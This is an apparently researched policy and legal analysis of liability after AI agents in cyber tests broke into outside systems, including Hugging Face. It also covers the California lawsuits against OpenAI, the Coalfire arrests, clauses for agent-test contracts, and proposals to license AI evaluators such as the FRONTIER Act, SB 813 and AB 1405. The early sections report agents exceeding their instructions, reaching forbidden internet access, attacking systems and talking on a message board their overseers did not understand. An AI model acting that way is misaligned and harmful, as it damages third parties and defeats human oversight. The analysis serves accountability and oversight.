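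Cohen and colleagues also see a plausible case that a company is reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some route to the internet. But section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so this argument does not remove the need to prove intentional access.

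The case would be much stronger with evidence that staff knew the agents were entering outsiders' systems and let them continue. The warnings OpenAI has described do not show this. Staff knew about forbidden internet access and an attack on OpenAI's own software, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how the agents were communicating. A lawsuit could produce internal records that support or contradict this account.

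OpenAI might also be liable under agency law, which generally makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even when the employees disobeyed instructions. OpenAI gave its agents tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face to complete them. But under this rule, the employee is a person who can commit a wrong. A court could extend the rule to AI agents by analogy, though this would be hard to reconcile with treating the agent as a tool.

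A victim suing for negligence would not have to prove intent, but would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the harm. The Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open. OpenAI's own findings would help a claimant. The company concluded that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not run that system on these tests.

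A claimant would also have to show that the harm was foreseeable. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites the May paper that introduced ExploitGym, in which 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 successes used flaws other than the assigned one. That is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own warnings, because a model can use a different flaw without leaving the test. Foreseeability will be easier to prove in future cases, because by 30 July the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) was already treating autonomous hacking by an agent as inevitable.

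The CFAA does not allow civil claims for negligent design of software, so a victim would have to sue for negligence under state law. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a company whose only loss was the cost of investigating might not recover it.

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 makes prosecution somewhat more likely. It directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but it does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

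### The California lawsuits

Hugging Face, which Nvidia announced in September it had agreed to buy, indicated that it would not take legal action, but others have sued. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed its case on 29 September, arguing that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control.

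LASST is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law to enforce the state's anti-hacking statute, and it wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems without authorisation. The group does not know of any agent having hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). This may be an obstacle, because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law generally have to show that they lost money or property. The anti-hacking claim has one advantage over a federal one, because the Ninth Circuit described the state statute as concerned with the person accessing a computer "or causing the access", which might describe a company whose test went wrong. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

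California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without having suffered a loss. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims in the suit he filed against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and allowing agents to access outside systems without authorisation. He also alleges a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than the testing is worth to society.

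Neither claim depends entirely on proving that someone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The 80 cases make it harder to present the July incident as a freak event, though they were not all confirmed cyberattacks.

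The state is seeking court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money or profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. The company also pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

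If the nuisance claim succeeds, outside evaluators could also face claims that their tests endangered the public, even if they had the developer's full permission.

### The Coalfire arrests

Even written permission from a public authority may not protect testers if another authority disputes it. In 2019 Iowa's judicial branch hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, were to try to get into court buildings as well as computer systems. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they say their instructions covered physical tests at five locations. The written rules allowed them to pick locks if they did no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*.

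On 11 September the two men entered the Dallas County courthouse at night. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go. They were still arrested, jailed for about 20 hours and charged with burglary, with bail set at $100,000. The courthouse belonged to the county, and the sheriff, Chad Leonard, did not accept that the state could authorise a break-in there.

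The judicial branch then made the testers' position worse. SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* reports that the branch confirmed it had hired Coalfire but said it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. The testers therefore faced disputes over both whether the state had the power to give permission and what it had permitted. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020.

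DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation, and settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026. They said the settlement confirmed that their work was authorised, but because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the state's permission bound the county.

The judicial branch was in much the same position as a company that rents space on a cloud platform. The company can give an evaluator permission to attack its own application, but the platform's owner may not recognise the company's permission to attack anything else.

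### Clauses for an agent test

The permission should list every system the agent may touch, with its address, its owner and the signature of someone entitled to consent for that owner. The agent's instructions should state that all other systems are off limits. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where its models could look, and the company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented the intrusions.

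The contract should make one party responsible for checking, before each series of runs, that the agent cannot reach anything outside the list of permitted systems. Anthropic and Irregular could each have made this check. The contract should also require live monitoring, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about.

Any contact with an unlisted system should end the run, and either party should be able to stop the test without the other's agreement. OpenAI now expects responders to severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A contract could adopt the same rule and require written approval before the test restarts. The agent also needs a way to give up on a task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents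 discussed on their message board.

**Notice to third parties.** Cloud hosts and service owners should know the dates of the test and have a phone number that someone always answers. Advance notice to the county might have spared the Coalfire testers a night in jail, although it could have spoiled the test if the guards had found out. The contract should set a deadline, such as 24 hours, for notifying anyone the agent harms. Anthropic identified its three incidents by 24 July and contacted the victims on 27 July, but the earliest intrusion dated from April.

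An **indemnity** clause decides which party pays if an outsider sues. A fair clause would make the evaluator pay for mistakes in isolating the network, and the developer pay if it concealed what it knew about the model. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the risks they considered and who approved it. This record would also help settle disputes over who pays. It could help rebut a charge of recklessness, but it could also prove that the company knew about a danger and went ahead. An indemnity does not prevent a prosecution or stop a victim from suing either party. A small nonprofit would need insurance or a cap on what it owes.

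## Proposals for federal licensing of evaluators in the United States

Under a testing contract, the developer decides who is fit to test its models. Several proposals before the US Congress would give part of that decision to the Department of Commerce, which would license, register or employ the people who assess the largest AI companies. Congress has passed none of them. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026.

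### Regulatory markets

The bill follows an idea called regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They meant it for technologies that change faster than officials can write rules. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private bodies to make sure companies achieve it. Each company must hire one of these bodies but can choose which. The bodies compete to find better or cheaper methods, while the government monitors the results and withdraws licences from bodies that fail.

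A private body could win customers by being lenient, and the scheme depends on the government noticing. The government can do so if accidents happen often enough to count. Leniency is much harder to detect when the risk is a catastrophe, because a careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years before anything went wrong.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act largely for the reasons Hadfield and Clark give. It likes that the bill licenses competing verifiers and doesn't write a single testing method into law. It also welcomes the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

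### Which developers the bill covers

The FRONTIER Act started as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. They split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act uses the usual threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 computing operations, and counts any later fine-tuning towards it. It classifies the developers of these models by revenue and AI spending, measured across the whole corporate group over the previous 36 months.

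| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Outside review required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None, but it must report how far it used third parties to assess each new model |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

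A developer moves up a tier only if it meets both the spending and the revenue thresholds. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on AI but sold nothing would therefore avoid even the yearly audit, unless a corporate affiliate had enough revenue. This is odd because the bill treats a company's internal use of a model as a possible source of catastrophe, and a laboratory with no products might use its models only internally. The Commerce Department could not fix this by regulation, since the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

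The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants wider coverage, with mandatory audits for all frontier developers, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser, the institute's director of US policy, said that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

### An audit without a licence, an assessment with one

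The compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed its own frontier AI framework, the rules it must publish for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor does not need a licence, and the developer can choose one without needing a public body's approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

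The assessment examines whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, but sets the threshold for concern so high that no model would reach it. An auditor could truthfully report that the developer did everything it promised, while an IVO would have to report that the promise was inadequate.

In the June draft, one licensed body reviewed both a developer's compliance and the adequacy of its safeguards. *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) defines this as a combined "audit and assessment". Separating the two jobs in July let audits begin without waiting for licences, but also removed the government's check on who performs the audits.

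The IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or escape from the developer's control.

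An evaluator such as SecureBio can measure how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but that measurement doesn't settle whether the model's benefits to medicine outweigh the danger, and the bill contains no formula for deciding. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the developer passed. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government is supposed to decide what outcome it wants, but this definition leaves much of that choice to the assessor unless the regulations are more specific.

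The bill also does not expressly require an IVO to test a model. It defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, and the definition does not include Hadfield's "crash test". An IVO would probably have to run tests to judge safeguards properly, and the regulations could require them.

### Getting and losing a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists IVO licensing among three sets of rules that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

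Applicants would submit a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods they would use, how they would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them, and how they would keep their methods up to date. The plan would also name any subcontractors and describe the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences, although the bill doesn't specify who would sit on the panels.

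Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The bill does not define independence, so the regulations would determine whether the free computing that METR accepts from developers counts against it. Accenture would find it harder to show independence because of its other business with Anthropic. The regulations must require IVOs to report their funding and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill prohibits the compliance auditor's fee from depending on its findings, but does not itself apply that rule to IVOs.

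The Under Secretary must also find that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. No applicant could meet this condition if it were read literally, because an assessor can find a weakness and recommend a correction but cannot make the developer act. The grounds for revocation are more realistic. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if models the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out.

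This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to put every weakness in writing. That should counteract the temptation to please a client, though it could also produce long lists of minor recommendations that hide the serious ones. An IVO can also lose its licence if its plan is misleading, it seriously departs from the plan, it loses its independence, it breaches its duties or technology makes its methods obsolete.

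The duty to hire an IVO begins no earlier than one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on work, so it would never begin if no applicant qualified. If the July text became law on 1 February 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 31 July. If the first licence followed on 1 November, very large developers would have until 1 November 2028 to hire an IVO, nine months after the deadline for the first compliance audits.

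### What an IVO may see and must report

At a very large developer, a licensed IVO would have a legal right to much of what evaluators now negotiate for. The developer must give it timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. Security rules must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The compliance auditor has weaker access rights: the developer may limit note-taking and copying or insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. An IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

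IVOs decide how often to report, but they must do so at least every six months. If an IVO sent a report on 1 March, the deadlines would run as follows:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| By 15 March | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections |
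| Within seven days of that reply, so by 22 March at the latest | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| By 31 March | The developer files its response with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report |

The first report goes to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the findings before the government reads them. OpenAI had the power to do that with METR's evaluation in June. The developer still prepares the public version. It may remove trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have joined the scheme, can have the Under Secretary review a redaction they think goes too far. The bill gives the IVO no right to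 request a review or to publish the report itself. Reports held by the government are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

If an IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier report, for example that a model has gained a new ability, it has seven days to send the developer a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. The developer must file both with the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report.

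If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including one to check an earlier IVO's findings.

None of these deadlines depends on when a developer releases a model. A developer could receive a report in March, release a more capable model in May and wait until September for the next scheduled report, unless the IVO or the Under Secretary intervened.

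### Penalties and immunity

A very large developer that fails to hire an IVO, withholds access or misses a filing faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Withholding a single document for 30 days could cost $30 million. But the bill sets no penalty for rejecting an IVO's recommendation. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might cover such rejections or only the IVO's own mistakes.

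Without such a rule, a developer could file an IVO's opinion that its safeguards were inadequate, publish the redacted report on time and carry on until the risk became imminent. Fathom supports the bill but identified this weakness. Its priority is giving the government more ways to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is close.

The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting anything material in a report, but sets no fine for doing so. The main sanction is loss of the licence. If a catastrophic risk materialises from a model that an IVO assessed while licensed, nobody can sue the IVO for the resulting loss under federal or state law, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The claimant must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. An IVO that followed its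 obligations and the regulations cannot be found to have committed it.

A power company that lost $2 billion in an AI-driven cyberattack could not recover any of it from an IVO that had carelessly approved the model. It could not recover even if the IVO had lied, because the exception doesn't cover losses of property or money.

Without immunity, a small nonprofit might never apply for a licence, because it could not pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. That is a reason to protect verifiers that make honest mistakes, but not to stop people who lost only property from suing a verifier that deliberately misled the public.

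### What happens to unlicensed testers

The bill requires a licence from anyone "seeking to act as an IVO", but does not prohibit other people from testing models or publishing what they find. A university team could still question a public chatbot about fraud without a licence. However, the bill contains no safe harbour for research, so it would not protect the team if its testing broke the platform's terms of service.

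The bill does not change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the ban on circumvention. A licence would give an IVO access to the developer's systems, but no permission from anyone else. The immunity for IVOs covers civil claims for loss from a catastrophic risk, so it would not excuse a crime such as creating illegal images. It also would not cover the ordinary cost of cleaning up after an agent test that reached a third party's server.

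The nonprofit in the pre-release test can take part without its own licence. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess whether its models will exceed its risk thresholds, and those third parties need no licence. An IVO may also subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist. The subcontractor must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts and confidentiality, although the immunity clause mentions only the licensed IVO. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so an early test would not trigger the public report that the bill requires for a release. In each case, the nonprofit still needs an invitation from the developer or the IVO.

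The July bill does not stop a company from dismissing an employee for what they told an IVO. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, although any member of the public can confidentially report a critical safety incident to the government. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

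### The revised bill

Most of the opposition concerned preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption clause over seven weeks of consultation, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

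The July version still barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing. The Foundation for American Innovation, which found the bill unusually promising, took this to mean that the federal framework would override new state laws on auditing. A state could not then have required a developer to get a certificate or give an evaluator access to its model. A state scheme that only recognises evaluators, such as California's for IVOs, would have been less likely to be overridden because it places no duty on developers.

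On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that reverses this approach. Under "floor preemption", state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would stay in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so the July bill remained the most complete published version of the licensing rules.

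A federal floor has a practical drawback for evaluators, who might need a federal licence for one report and a state's recognition for another, with different tests of independence. The alternative in July would have prevented states from adding to the federal rules, which was worse for anyone who thought those rules too weak.

The bill also lost its Republican co-leader with the revision, at least for now. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the July version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version.

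### The rival proposals

By 4 December, two other proposals were competing with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft in Congress.

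| Proposal | Who assesses the models | Status the assessor needs | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private IVOs | A federal licence | An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Private IVOs | IVO status | Refusing to approve its release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | A government role | The Secretary of Commerce blocks its release |
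| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators | Registration with the Commerce Department | A court order that the department requests |

The MONITOR Act would license models as well as rely on IVOs, so an assessor's findings could matter before a release. Under the FRONTIER Act's six-month cycle, the findings might arrive months after it. Licensing would also put much more pressure on the assessor, because an unfavourable report could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

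Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three congressional proposals, partly because models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, whereas the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. The SAFE AI Act would also make government evaluators harder to exclude than the UK AI Security Institute was when Anthropic declined to give it Claude Mythos 5.1. The biggest problem they see is delay, since most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

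The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Someone in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim against the developer. Developers might respond by letting fewer outsiders run risky agent tests, since they could be liable if an evaluator failed to isolate the network properly.

Anthropic's draft has the least demanding requirements for evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate each company and its frontier models. Companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. A register can be ready sooner than a licensing system and excludes fewer small organisations, but it gives the public little evidence that the evaluators on it are competent.

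Evaluators would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour limit, but counts it from when the IVO identifies the danger. On the reported wording, an evaluator that found a serious danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to tell the government. The government could stop a model over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, a shorter list than the FRONTIER Act's, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

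An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's draft bill would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments, and would require developers to test their models and have them independently evaluated. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as strong.

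### Private assessors or public ones

Fathom wants competing private verifiers, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a case for public ones. The paper, a commentary on a policy blueprint that also relied on private assessors, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. It argues that with so few to assess, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch.

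In a market with five customers, an IVO might depend on one or two clients for most of its income, and the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if that left a developer without an assessor. The FRONTIER Act accounts for some of these problems by requiring a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Public assessors do not depend on clients, but they need money and staff. The institute warns that a requirement for government review will be effective only if CAISI can keep pace with every frontier release.

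Government evaluators could run the most sensitive tests and check a sample of private assessments, while licensed bodies did the routine work. The FRONTIER Act's power to order a repeat assessment would provide some of this checking, but another private IVO would carry it out rather than a government evaluator.

Congress will probably have to start again on any licensing bill in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no fewer than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A bill without enough votes to override a veto would need the signature of President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to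 hire external safety auditors, but there is no federal licence for those auditors.

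## State registers, designations and accreditation

While Congress considers federal licences for AI evaluators, California will soon offer them official status under two laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert assessors as IVOs, and AB 1405 requires some AI auditors to register. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, said the laws probably preview what other states will do in 2027. New York is considering accreditation, Illinois requires audits but gives auditors no official status, and Virginia considered a licence but chose a study instead.

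Registration usually means disclosure without a test of competence. Designation means that a public body has checked an organisation against published criteria, and accreditation formally recognises it as competent for particular work. The legal consequences of each status matter more than its label. California will require registration for certain audits without first testing competence. It will check the expertise of organisations that want to be IVOs, but no work will require that designation. New York's proposed accreditation would check competence and control who may do the work, so it would amount to a role licence.

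### Designation under SB 813

California's SB 813 makes the Government Operations Agency responsible for designation (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the agency must write the application rules, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The law sets no date for the first designation.

Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. They must submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check their claims. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law doesn't define how much expertise is enough.

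An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, as long as the result does not affect whether or how much it is paid. It must not depend on the company for its operations or management. As under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to decide whether accepting free computing power from a developer compromises an evaluator's independence.

The agency's suspension procedures must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor record-keeping, failure to follow appropriate standards, cybersecurity lapses, and any other conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. None of these automatically leads to suspension.

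Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes changes in its governance, funding or application details. It doesn't have to include any findings about AI models. An earlier version of the bill would have required IVOs to report on whether existing safeguards were adequate for the risks they had observed.

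*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before building or releasing a model in California. The law gives IVOs no right to access models and no protection if they break a platform's terms. A developer's main incentive to hire an IVO would be to reassure customers or help its defence in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

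### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

In March 2025 the bill offered developers a much larger benefit, protection from liability. California's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

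The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticises the bill's liability protection as near-total immunity. Committee staff imagined a company that puts certified software in a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, sends the cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer, and the certifier would have risked only the loss of its designation. The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for customers.

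The bill's sponsor, Fathom, had an interest in the outcome. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify, and that it was one of them. The bill would have required the attorney general to designate at least one organisation.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. The presumption protected only developers, and a claimant could overcome it with evidence. It gave developers much less than the defence would have, because people who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway. The bill then stalled over its costs, which the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls unknown but potentially significant. The committee held the bill back on 23 May (Plural Policy, 2025).

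When the bill returned in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission that would designate IVOs, which would certify models. By June the commission was also to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for IVOs to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

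Amendments to California's SB 813 on 24 August removed the commission and the state-written standards. Six days later, the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate passed it with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed credible safety standards. The final law allows much the same, so developers gained little new legal protection.

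### The arguments for and against designation

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still had objections after the 24 August amendments. It set them out the next day in a letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). BSA thought it premature to create official assessors before the legislature had decided which uses of AI needed outside checks. It preferred that companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems.

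The Assembly committee's staff, by contrast, concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a system for deciding who could perform them. Several California bills, including the one that became the state's frontier AI law, had started with an audit requirement and lost it. Industry groups had argued that AI auditing lacked agreed standards and rules of professional conduct. If the system and the audit requirement each had to wait for the other, California would get neither. SB 813 is a reasonable way to avoid that deadlock, although it leaves the audit requirement for another law.

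BSA's criticism of the qualifications is stronger. SB 813 does not require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, to have done comparable work, or to have their methods independently validated. BSA feared that customers and courts would trust the state's designation more than it deserved. The agency could add stricter requirements, though new evaluators would struggle to show a long track record in such a young field.

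BSA also pointed out that the law gives "identified" standards weight in court without specifying who identifies them or how. Working groups will help identify standards, but the text contains no procedure for adopting one. Companies might also buy audits in case a jury asked why they hadn't. BSA wanted a clause stating that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence, but the enacted law does not include one.

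TechNet, another trade group, worried about conflicting state rules and cited a separate IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

Fathom argued for flexible private verifiers, as it later did when supporting the FRONTIER Act. It compared IVOs to the private bodies that set accounting standards and certify environmentally friendly buildings. The comparison fits the January version better than the final one, which has no certificates or state-approved standards. The law still gives buyers and other governments a public list of criteria for judging evaluators.

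### Registration under AB 1405

AB 1405 applies to "covered AI audits", which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The agency may open the registry as late as that day, which would leave auditors no time to register before the ban begins.

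An auditor must give the agency its business name, contact details, certifications and accreditations, a description of its services, and a list of the California laws under which it works. It must also supply a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

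Registered auditors must use staff who together have the skills for the job, but the agency doesn't test those skills before adding an auditor to the list. The law also bars several kinds of conduct:

- An auditor may not assess a company if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the company.
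- Staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.
- The auditor may not assign someone who had a significant role in the audited work as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.
- It may not silence or punish employees who report its violations.

The audit report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in the auditor's access. This would help anyone who later saw the report, because a clean result means less if the company withheld its most capable model.

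Licensed accountants and accounting firms must still register, but they can satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their own professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant or firm has broken the law, California's accountancy board investigates. This avoids duplicate rules and gives accounting firms an advantage over AI specialists, who have no equivalent professional body.

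The agency can remove other auditors from the registry and refer them to the attorney general, after giving them notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. But its express power to investigate covers only registered auditors. AB 1405 sets no fine for someone who ignores the registry, though the attorney general might sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which the state uses for part of its case against OpenAI.

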